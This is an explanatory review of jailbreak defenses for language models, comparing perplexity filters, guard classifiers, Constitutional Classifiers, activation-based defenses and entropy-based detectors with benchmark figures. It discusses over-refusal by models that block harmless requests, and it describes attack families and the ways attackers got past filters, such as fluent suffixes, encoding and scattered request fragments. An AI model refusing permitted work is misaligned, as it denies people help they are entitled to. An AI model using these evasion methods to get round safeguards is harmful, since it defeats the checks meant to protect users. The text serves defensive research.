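# Fixed and entropy-guided criteria for telling harmful prompts from benign ones in jailbreak defense

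## What a jailbreak defense has to decide

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained language model give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. This procedure doesn't exclude harmful continuations, so developers add safety training, a later round of training, often on human preferences, that steers the model away from them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A jailbreak gets around the refusal, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story.

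A jailbreak defense is anything a developer adds to stop jailbreaks. Some defenses change the model through more training, and others screen its inputs or outputs. Many screening defenses compute a score for a prompt and compare it with a threshold. The score and threshold together make up the defense's criterion, and researchers disagree about where the threshold should come from. In *MirrorShield*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that existing defenses mostly rely on "predefined static criteria", which they consider too rigid for attacks that keep changing. Their alternative uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is, to compare each prompt with harmless text generated for that prompt.

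### Two errors and a threshold

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) formally defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for a harmful goal G such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. Here LLM(P) is the model's answer, JUDGE is a function that decides whether the answer fulfils the goal, and P may be any sequence of tokens of any length. A defense that screens prompts has only P to work with, because only the attacker knows G and the model has not yet answered. It can fail by letting a jailbreak through (a missed attack) or by blocking a harmless request (an over-refusal).

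Over-refusal is easy to underrate. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Their opening example is a chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family that refused to say where to buy a can of coke because it mistook the drink for the drug. With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), the model fully refused 38% of 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. These figures are from 2023 and cover only one model, but the cause that Röttger and colleagues suggest, oversensitivity to particular words, is a risk for any filter based only on words.

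An invented example shows how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose a defense scores every prompt from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious prompts, and blocks any prompt that reaches a threshold. Five jailbreaks score 90, 80, 60, 50 and 30. Five benign prompts score 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5.

| Threshold | Jailbreaks missed (of 5) | Benign prompts blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
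| 75 | 3 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the benign prompt at 70 scores higher than three of the jailbreaks. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. Eliminating both requires a score on which the two groups do not overlap.

A common way to choose a threshold is to first decide what error rate is acceptable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which addresses the related problem of hostile instructions hidden in retrieved material such as emails, sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags a chosen share of benign emails. That share has to be very small, since ordinary prompts presumably far outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a filter that catches 90% of jailbreaks and blocks only 1% of benign prompts will block 90 jailbreaks and 999 benign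 prompts out of every 100,000 prompts.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of benign prompts blocked as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it is 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. In the example, the jailbreaks at 90 and 80 score higher than all five benign prompts, those at 60 and 50 score higher than four each, and the one at 30 scores higher than three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

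AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which means that the ranking has reversed. If the five benign prompts are replaced with harmless ones on touchy subjects, scoring 95, 85, 70, 65 and 40, the same jailbreaks under the same scoring method score higher in only 9 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.36. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) reports this reversal for an entropy-based score on three real models when ordinary benign prompts were replaced with ones that resemble harmful requests. An AUROC figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benign prompts were used.

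Even with well-chosen prompts, AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would deploy. A score that works well only when it blocks a third of benign traffic can have the same AUROC as one that works well when it blocks 1%, but only the second is useful for a public chatbot.

### Entropy and perplexity

Both quantities are defined in terms of surprise. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, so a certain outcome has zero surprise and a rare one has a lot. With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats.

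Shannon entropy is the surprise one should expect on average before the outcome is known:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a model with only four possible next tokens gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats, because one token is very likely to come next. If it gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy is about 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. Real vocabularies are much larger, and 100,000 equally likely tokens would give about 11.5 nats.

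Perplexity looks at the tokens that actually came. It averages their surprise over a text of N tokens and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their average surprise is about 1.04 nats, so their perplexity is about 2.83. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent text.

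Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, while perplexity measures how improbable the actual tokens were under the model. One can be low while the other is high. Suppose the model has the lopsided distribution above at every position, and one of the 0.01 tokens appears each time. The entropy stays at 0.17 nats because the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, but the perplexity is 100 because each token that appears had a probability of only 0.01.

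Entropy also applies more widely, because it can be computed for any probability distribution. Nikolenko and colleagues apply it to next-token predictions read from a model's middle layers, and Pu and colleagues apply it to attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.

Neither formula measures harm. A polite, grammatical request for help with a crime can be highly predictable, while *Lessons from Defending Gemini* names code, web addresses and mathematics as harmless material with naturally high perplexity. Nikolenko and colleagues add that linguistic ambiguity, prompt length and the way a model splits text into tokens affect next-token entropy. Any link between uncertainty and harm is therefore empirical, and it could hold for some kinds of attack and some models but not others.

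### What a defense measures, and what it compares the result with

The phrase "static versus entropy-guided" runs together two separate choices in the design of a criterion.

A designer has to choose whether a defense measures a prompt's wording, its meaning, or the model's uncertainty as it processes the prompt. A list of forbidden words measures wording, so it will treat killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) much like killing a person. Röttger and colleagues use this pair in their tests. A classifier trained to recognise harmful requests measures meaning.

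The designer also has to choose what to compare the measurement with. A static criterion uses the same preset level for every prompt. An input-relative criterion computes a reference for each prompt and measures how far the prompt departs from it.

The choice of what to measure is separate from the choice of what to compare it with. The perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, passes a prompt if its log perplexity is below a threshold T, so it measures the model's uncertainty but compares it with a fixed level. Pu and colleagues put perplexity thresholds in the same class as keyword lists. They are right about the comparison, but perplexity is closely related to the entropy in their own method. The score of Nikolenko and colleagues is also a mixed case, because it is entropy-guided but doesn't use a reference made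 for the individual prompt.

MirrorShield, the defense that Pu and colleagues built, measures attention entropy and compares the prompt with harmless texts of similar length and grammar. The comparison yields a ratio, and the defense treats the prompt as potentially harmful if the ratio falls below a threshold close to 1 that its designers set beforehand. An input-relative criterion therefore still uses a fixed threshold, but applies it to a ratio or a difference rather than to the raw score. This helps if the ratio or difference varies less across different kinds of benign prompt than the raw score does.

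If a defense like MirrorShield outperforms a perplexity filter, the improvement might come from the kind of entropy it measures, its use of a separate reference for each prompt, or something else in the system. We can't tell which from an experiment that changes them all at once.

### The main kinds of jailbreak

Attackers have found many ways to disguise or pad a harmful request:

- A random-looking suffix is a string of apparent gibberish that a search algorithm, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), finds and appends to the request.
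- Role-play and fiction present the request as part of a story or as the speech of a character.
- Persuasion surrounds the request with arguments for granting it, of the sort that work on people.
- Automated rewording has a second language model rephrase the request again and again until some version succeeds; a method called PAIR works this way.
- Translation puts the request into a language that was scarce in the model's training data.
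- Encoding and other obfuscation hide the telling words from a reader who looks only at the surface.
- In-context attacks put invented examples of compliance ahead of the request.

There is no agreed classification of jailbreak attacks. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, distinguish seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. *SoK* (2026) also lists seven types but divides the attacks differently. One of its types covers attacks that use signals leaked by the model, such as token probabilities, to guide their search. This type is defined by how the attacker found the prompt, so the prompt itself could take any form. A prompt filter receives only the finished text, and a gibberish suffix and a well-told story have hardly any textual features in common, even when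 both carry the same request.

Some attempts to get harmful answers use no disguise. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, 100 times each, at a common default setting for randomness. By the stricter of their automated judges, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, although the responses also included incoherent and unrelated text. This is not strictly a jailbreak, since nobody rewrote the requests, but a criterion tuned to the oddities of disguised prompts could miss plainly worded ones.

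### The test sets

Experiments on jailbreak defenses draw on a small stock of prompt collections, and much depends on which of them an experiment uses.

Three collections supply harmful requests. AdvBench has 520, written by a language model. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. Because of this repetition, some researchers, including Nguyen and colleagues, use a subset of 50 without near-duplicates. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation, and 110 of them involve images. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to address the faults of earlier collections. It has 313 questions in six categories, and they checked that current models refused each question and that each had a factual answer that a person could verify.

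The entries in these collections are mostly bare requests. Souly and colleagues call them forbidden prompts and reserve "jailbroken prompt" for what an attack method turns them into. A study that feeds unmodified AdvBench entries to a detector tests whether it recognises harmful requests, not whether it recognises jailbreaks.

For ordinary requests, researchers often use AlpacaEval or UltraChat. AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions chosen to represent what people typed into a public demonstration of a chat model (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). UltraChat consists of 1.5 million dialogues in which one copy of ChatGPT played the user and another the assistant (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*). Neither set is a hard test for a defense, because few of the prompts look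 dangerous.

Hard benign prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones in wording or subject, are a harder test. XSTest has 250 of them in ten types, including double meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games, plus 200 unsafe prompts that differ from these by as few words as possible. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a benign one on the same topic. For example, it pairs planning a fake charity for personal gain with describing businesses that have illegally used charitable donations for personal gain. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the benign items are borderline and that companies might disagree about refusing them, so a perfect score on the benign half may not be the right target.

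Jailbreak success is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. This rate depends on who or what judges the answers. Nguyen and colleagues attacked three models by translating requests into four low-resource languages. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model followed the StrongREJECT instructions to grade the same attack for specific and convincing content. They read the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

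Chao and colleagues compared six such judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 pairs of prompts and responses. The phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and wrongly marked 64.2% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. The best judge, a large language model with a custom prompt, reached 90.7% agreement. Measured success also depends on the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as jailbroken after a single success. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries.

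The way attack success is counted also affects a defense's success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. If a filter blocked every one of those translated prompts, the attack success rate would appear to fall from 96% to zero under phrase matching, but under the stricter count almost none of the prompts had succeeded without the filter.

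## Fixed criteria and where they fail

A fixed criterion may score how predictable a prompt's wording is, how likely the request is to break a written policy, or what happens inside the model as it processes the prompt. These criteria fail on different prompts, and only some of the failures come from using a fixed threshold.

### Perplexity filters

The perplexity filter appeared in the weeks after GCG's release in the summer of 2023. GCG tries out tokens in a suffix and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the suffixes have very high perplexity.

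Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all those with a genuine attack suffix scored above 200. The threshold with the best F2 score was 997. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to catching attacks. A filter at 1,000 had an F2 score of 87.2% on the test prompts.

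Alon and Kamfonas compared the attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections and found that some ordinary prompts had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were only a word or a short phrase. Code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols and words from other languages also raised perplexity. Because a GCG suffix makes a prompt long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length, which raised the F2 score to 94.2%. On the test set, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, which were ordinary prose with ordinary perplexity.

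In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so every plainly worded harmful request in that collection passes. Their filter detects suffixes and leaves undisguised requests to the model's own safety training. Across five open models, it let through at most 1% of the prompts with a GCG suffix, but it also blocked an average of 6.3% of the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval.

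A filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a suffix in a long text. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average surprise of 3 nats and suffix tokens 9 nats. A 20-token request with a 20-token suffix averages 6 nats, which is a perplexity of about 403. If the same suffix follows 200 tokens of ordinary text, the average drops to about 3.5 nats and the perplexity to about 35, not far above the 20 of the clean text. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by scoring each short stretch separately. Jain and colleagues tested one with ten-token windows, which caught every GCG prompt but blocked 8.9% of AlpacaEval prompts on average, and 16% with one of the five models. They judged that losing about one benign request in ten would be untenable, and suggested using the filter to pass suspicious prompts on to other defenses.

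An attacker who knows about the filter can also optimise for low perplexity. When Jain and colleagues gave perplexity a small weight in the search, almost every attack passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and a larger weight made the attack useless. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to ten worked better, with 32% passing the windowed filter and an average attack success rate of 52%. Suffixes that were both fluent and effective were therefore hard to find with the search algorithms of 2023. This difficulty helps defend against GCG, but an attacker can easily get fluent text by having a language model write a story or rephrase a request.

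Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, tested the filter of Alon and Kamfonas against several kinds of attack on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with little safety training. They counted how many of 50 harmful requests the model refused. With the filter, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 78% for GCG, but only from 6% to 12% for AutoDAN, an algorithm that evolves readable prompts, and from 30% to 40% for PAIR. For DeepInception, which sets the request inside layers of fiction, it fell from 10% to 2%, a difference of four prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* similarly reports that the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against a readable one.

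The fixed threshold causes only some of these failures. A separate threshold for code or for another language might remove many of the false alarms, but it would not catch the handwritten jailbreaks, because their perplexity does not distinguish them from benign prompts.

### Classifiers trained on a written policy

A guard model is a language model trained to judge conversations instead of taking part in them. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, is a well-known example. Its input is a list of harm categories with descriptions, followed by the conversation. It learns from labelled examples to reply "safe", or "unsafe" and the category. A defense can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and block the conversation if the score passes a threshold.

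This criterion is fixed because it uses the same categories, trained weights and threshold for every prompt, but it responds to what a request means rather than how predictable its wording is.

Recent tests indicate roughly how often guard models block harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares three guard models on one set of benign prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tests Llama Guard on AlpacaEval and on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to provoke over-refusal. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces the guard model LR-Guard and tests it on XSTest and on WildJailbreak, whose benign prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks.

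| Guard model | Benign prompts | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | *GuardrailAgent*'s own set | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard | *GuardrailAgent*'s own set | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | *GuardrailAgent*'s own set | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard | AlpacaEval | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard | OR-Bench | 2.2% |
| LR-Guard | XSTest | 4.0% |
| LR-Guard | WildJailbreak | 9.05% |

LR-Guard blocks benign prompts more than twice as often when they look like jailbreaks, so the rows can't be used to rank the detectors. A low rate of blocked benign prompts also means little without the same detector's rate of missed attacks. LR-Guard missed 3.3% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, according to its developers. *HE-Guardrail* reports that the detectors JBShield and GradSafe blocked only one and three of 1,805 benign prompts, respectively, and attributes this to more permissive rules rather than better detection.

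*TRACE* (2026), the broadest of these comparisons, measured both errors for 18 guard models. The balance between the two errors varied widely across the models. Google's ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 blocked harmless material far more often than they missed harmful material. Encoded text weakened the guard models more than any other kind of attack.

*DecipherGuard* (2025) had already found a large gap between guards on disguised text. It tested Llama Guard, OpenAI Moderation, Google's Perspective API and a perplexity filter on ten kinds of jailbreak. Its own system stopped 94% of the attacks, which it reports as 36% to 65% better than the existing guards. On obfuscated prompts, it reports a margin of 74% to 98% over OpenAI Moderation. These figures come from the developers of a competing product, but they agree with *TRACE* about where guard models are weak. If the chatbot can decode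 a message and the guard cannot, the request gets through however well the policy describes it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested policy-trained classifiers on a much larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In their example for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. The developers then translate and paraphrase these examples, recast them as known types of jailbreak, and add a pool of ordinary harmless queries.

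They train two classifiers on the resulting data. One classifies the prompt, and the other estimates, at each token the model generates, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the second classifier stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a domain. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

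This was a demanding test, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate too high for any public chatbot. A filter that strict will also stop many attacks that a more lenient one would miss.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered only chemical weapons and had an acceptable refusal rate. They chose its thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms under preset limits, such as 5% on single prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, even though these attacks used disguises that were not in the training data. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was larger for chemistry questions.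 Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

The bounty programme's thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested a stricter system than the one that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Even so, the results are strong evidence that a fixed criterion need not be superficial. The classifiers apply the same rule to every prompt, and that rule can recognise a forbidden request written in French or framed as role-play.

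Developers can also change the rule between releases. Sharma and colleagues moved their classifier from one subject to another by rewriting the constitution, generating new examples and training again. This answers much of the complaint by Pu and colleagues that static criteria are too rigid. But retraining cannot help on the day a new attack appears, because developers first have to discover the attack. The classifier also covers only the subjects on its list, so one trained on chemical weapons does not protect against fraud.

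*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such repair. Further attacks on the 2025 design had exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could get past the classifier on prompts by scattering pieces of a harmful request through innocent text and having the model reassemble them. They could also ask for the answer in code words or metaphors, which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. These disguises make the model less accurate because it has to work through them. On a set of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between those two figures suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

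The remedy was a classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues ran a new bounty programme with eight target questions and counted every attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about four.

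The final system adds a low-compute first check on all traffic, and attackers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Nobody in the programme found an attack that answered all eight questions in comparable detail, although expert attackers outside it broke an intermediate version using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction of the older design. They compare the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold, but the reconstruction is the closer comparison. Both designs refused far less than a perplexity filter does, though the filter was tested on AlpacaEval rather than real traffic.

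### Fixed boundaries in a model's activations

The first, low-compute check in that system is a linear probe on the chatbot's activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary between text it classifies as harmful and text it classifies as harmless.

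A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the chatbot computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues tested one on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built on a small Claude model, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

Gao and colleagues argue for a differently shaped boundary. Earlier researchers had disagreed about where in a model a jailbreak takes effect, and Gao and colleagues suspected this was because their samples contained around 100 prompts. They collected 32,507 prompts, of which 20,000 were benign, 8,556 were harmful prompts that Vicuna-7B normally refuses, and 3,951 were jailbreaks from seven attack methods. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations at the last token in each layer.

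Gao and colleagues plotted the results in two dimensions and found that the harmful prompts formed a cluster, with most jailbreaks outside it. They call the cluster's edge the safety boundary. On their account, the model detects harm inside the boundary, and a jailbreak works by moving a harmful request out of it. The shift begins in the lowest layers and is largest in the low and middle ones.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea by pushing the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. Without a push, the model refused more than 99% of the time. As the distance grew, refusals declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply within a narrow range, which they take as the position of the boundary. The drop came at larger distances in deeper layers. But they counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, a method that Chao and colleagues found unreliable. A large random push can also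 garble the output. One of the examples from Gao and colleagues begins in the middle of a sentence, and another turns into a slide presentation. Some of the decline may therefore come from damage to the model rather than a loss of caution.

The study also concludes that no straight boundary separates harmful from benign activations in most layers. This seems to conflict with the linear probe's success, but both results may be right, because they come from different models and subjects and the probe combines all layers. The evidence for the claim also has a problem, because groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separate in the full 4,096-dimensional space of Vicuna-7B's activations.

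The defense that Gao and colleagues built on this finding, Activation Boundary Defense, does not block prompts. It pulls extreme activations back towards the cluster and leaves the model to refuse on its own. In a few chosen layers, it replaces an activation value x with

x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average value for that layer, computed from 400 harmful AdvBench requests, and α and β are constants. The tanh function is nearly a straight line close to zero and flattens out at 1 and −1. If α and β are both 1, a value 0.1 above the average stays about 0.1 above it, while a value 3 above the average ends up only about 0.995 above it. An automatic search picks the layers and constants that give the most refusals with the fewest changes. For Vicuna-7B it settled on layers 5 and 12 of 32. Gao and colleagues call the defense adaptive because larger deviations get larger corrections,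 but the average and the constants are the same for every prompt, which makes the criterion a static one.

The reported average defense success rate is over 98%, but the detailed results are less even. On the smaller test of 50 requests, the average for Llama 2, including requests without any attack, was 98.4%, but Llama 2 already refused 78.8% with no defense. For Vicuna-7B, the average rose from 27.6% to 75.6%. All GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B failed, as did 76% of PAIR attacks, 58% of DeepInception attacks and 44% of AutoDAN attacks. In a wider test on all of AdvBench, the average was 86.5%, and the rate for AutoDAN was only 20.8%.

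Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to Vicuna's limited safety training, which leaves it without a clear boundary to enforce. The automatic search may also have contributed, since it tuned the defense only against GCG suffixes.

The AutoDAN result is also hard to reconcile with the theory. To check that the defense worked as intended, Gao and colleagues drew a sphere around 80% of the harmful activations and counted how many jailbreaks fell inside it. Fewer than 40% did without the defense, but all of them did with it, for every type of attack. Yet more than half of the AutoDAN prompts still got past Vicuna-7B. An activation inside the harmful region evidently does not guarantee a refusal, so the region can't fully explain how jailbreaks work.

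The same experiments also tested Intention Analysis, a defense that has the model state the purpose of a request before answering it. It stopped every attack on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, but it nearly doubled the running time and lowered the average quality of Vicuna's answers to everyday instructions from 3.28 to 2.69 on a five-point scale. Activation Boundary Defense scored 3.33 for quality and added almost no running time.

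Those scores come from general tasks such as reasoning, mathematics and coding, so they give little evidence of how the defense handles hard benign prompts. It could fail on these because it pulls every prompt's extreme values towards the average of harmful requests, and a harmless question about poisons may already be close to that average.

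## Which entropy is measured, and how well it separates prompts

A language model produces many probability distributions as it reads a prompt and writes an answer. A defense can compute the entropy of any of them, so two entropy-guided detectors can have little else in common. The choice of distribution determines how early a defense can act and how much access to the model it needs.

| Signal | What the probabilities describe | When it is available | Access needed |
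|---|---|---|---|
| Early-answer entropy | The next token, at the first few positions of the answer | After a few tokens | Probabilities of the tokens the model chose |
| Response entropy | The next token, at every position of the answer | After the whole answer | Probabilities of all possible tokens |
| Semantic entropy | The different meanings found among several answers to one prompt | After several answers | Only the text of the answers |
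| Intermediate-layer entropy | The next token as predicted from a middle layer, at each position of the prompt | Before the answer begins | The model's activations and output weights |

Attention entropy, which MirrorShield uses, is also available before the answer begins but requires the model's attention weights. Early-answer, response and semantic entropy depend on how the model responds, so they might reflect a conflict between the request and the model's safety training. Intermediate-layer entropy describes only how the model processes the prompt.

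### The first ten tokens of an answer

Safety training shows a model many examples of refusals, so its refusals should be highly predictable. Its answers to everyday questions should be fairly predictable too. A jailbreak elicits a kind of answer that was rare in training, so the model should be less certain of each word in it. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SENTRY on this expectation in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*.

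SENTRY lets the model write ten tokens and searches them for stock refusal phrases. If it finds one, it treats the attack as a failure. Otherwise it computes a score called TokenSAR, which other researchers had developed to detect made-up facts:

TokenSAR = −Σ rᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of its answer, and rᵢ is that token's relevance. SENTRY finds relevance by deleting each token, measuring how much the sentence's meaning changes, and scaling the results to add up to 1. TokenSAR averages the surprise at each token, giving more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and relevances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The plain average surprise is 0.34 nats, but TokenSAR is 0.49 because the least certain token matters most to the meaning.

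Rubenbauer and colleagues call this predictive entropy, but the formula, like perplexity, uses only the probability of the token that appeared, not the whole distribution. In their experiments the model always generated its most probable token, so a high score means that even that token was far from certain.

The experiment covered eight open models, each tested on 50 benign prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, the score averaged over the middle half of the prompts was 0.15 for benign prompts, 0.12 for plain harmful requests and 0.44 for jailbreaks. The typical probability of a token in the answer fell from about 86% on benign prompts to about 64% on jailbreaks. The gap was larger on Mistral 7B, where benign prompts averaged 0.12 and jailbreaks 0.59.

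On Falcon3 7B, jailbreaks scored 0.09, below the 0.21 of benign prompts. This fits the theory, because none of the attacks on Falcon3 succeeded and refusals should score low. On Vicuna 13B, jailbreaks also scored slightly below benign prompts, although nearly all of them succeeded. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, which leaves the model with no confident tendency to refuse that a jailbreak could disrupt. But a small DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the plain harmful requests, more than Vicuna did, and still showed one of the widest gaps, from 0.12 to 0.81. The compliance figure may be too high, because a ten-token search misses any later refusal. If it is roughly right, safety training can't be the whole explanation.

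Rubenbauer and colleagues' experiment can't show whether a model was uncertain because the request was harmful or because the prompt was bizarre, since they put no harmless requests into the wrapper they used for the jailbreaks. For most of the models, all 50 harmful requests went into the same wrapper, which combined role-play, irrelevant words scattered through the text, a made-up code and instructions not to refuse, so the experiment tested only one disguise. On the DeepSeek model, the middle half of the jailbreak scores were all 0.81, presumably because the answers opened with the same words.

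SENTRY's entropy-guided criterion uses a fixed threshold, set at the third quartile of benign prompts' scores. A developer can set it without collecting any attacks, but it wrongly flags a quarter of the benign prompts used to set it. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful jailbreak, and 72% of its alarms were correct. The 72% figure depends on the mix of prompts in the test, about a third of which were jailbreaks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a filter that flagged a quarter of benign prompts would raise nearly 250 false alarms for every jailbreak it caught.

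The threshold also depends on which benign prompts the developer uses. With the 50 benign prompts, it is 0.21 for Llama 3 8B. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored 2,000 prompts from a public collection and kept those the model did not refuse, a quarter scored above 0.34 and the average of the middle half was 0.24. A threshold of 0.21 would flag well over a quarter of that larger sample, and perhaps half. Rubenbauer and colleagues still consider the small sample representative enough.

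They also ran a larger test with 600 prompts based on XSTest and reported F1 scores, which give equal weight to the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct. For jailbreaks, SENTRY scored between 0.77 and 0.82 on four Llama models and Mistral, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. It beat a small version of Llama Guard on all seven, but Llama Guard was given only ten tokens of each answer and needs a longer passage to detect harm. The comparison with plain average surprise is more informative. On Llama 3 8B, relevance weighting raised the share of alarms that were correct from 53% to 72% without missing any more attacks, but it made no difference on Llama 2.

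Rubenbauer and colleagues report that SENTRY had a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 1.0 for XSTest's benign prompts. If recall means the share of benign prompts that SENTRY let through, it flagged 30% of them. The researchers did not test attackers who aim for a low score.

### The whole answer

A defense that waits for the complete answer can average the entropy over all its tokens. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, did this with the full next-token distribution:

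H̄ = (1/T) Σ Hₜ

where Hₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction at position t and T is the number of tokens in the answer. They ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models with safety training and compared the safe answers, mostly refusals, with the harmful ones.

| Model | Mean entropy, safe answers | Mean entropy, harmful answers | Gap | Best possible separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 57 points |
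| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 53 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 48 points |

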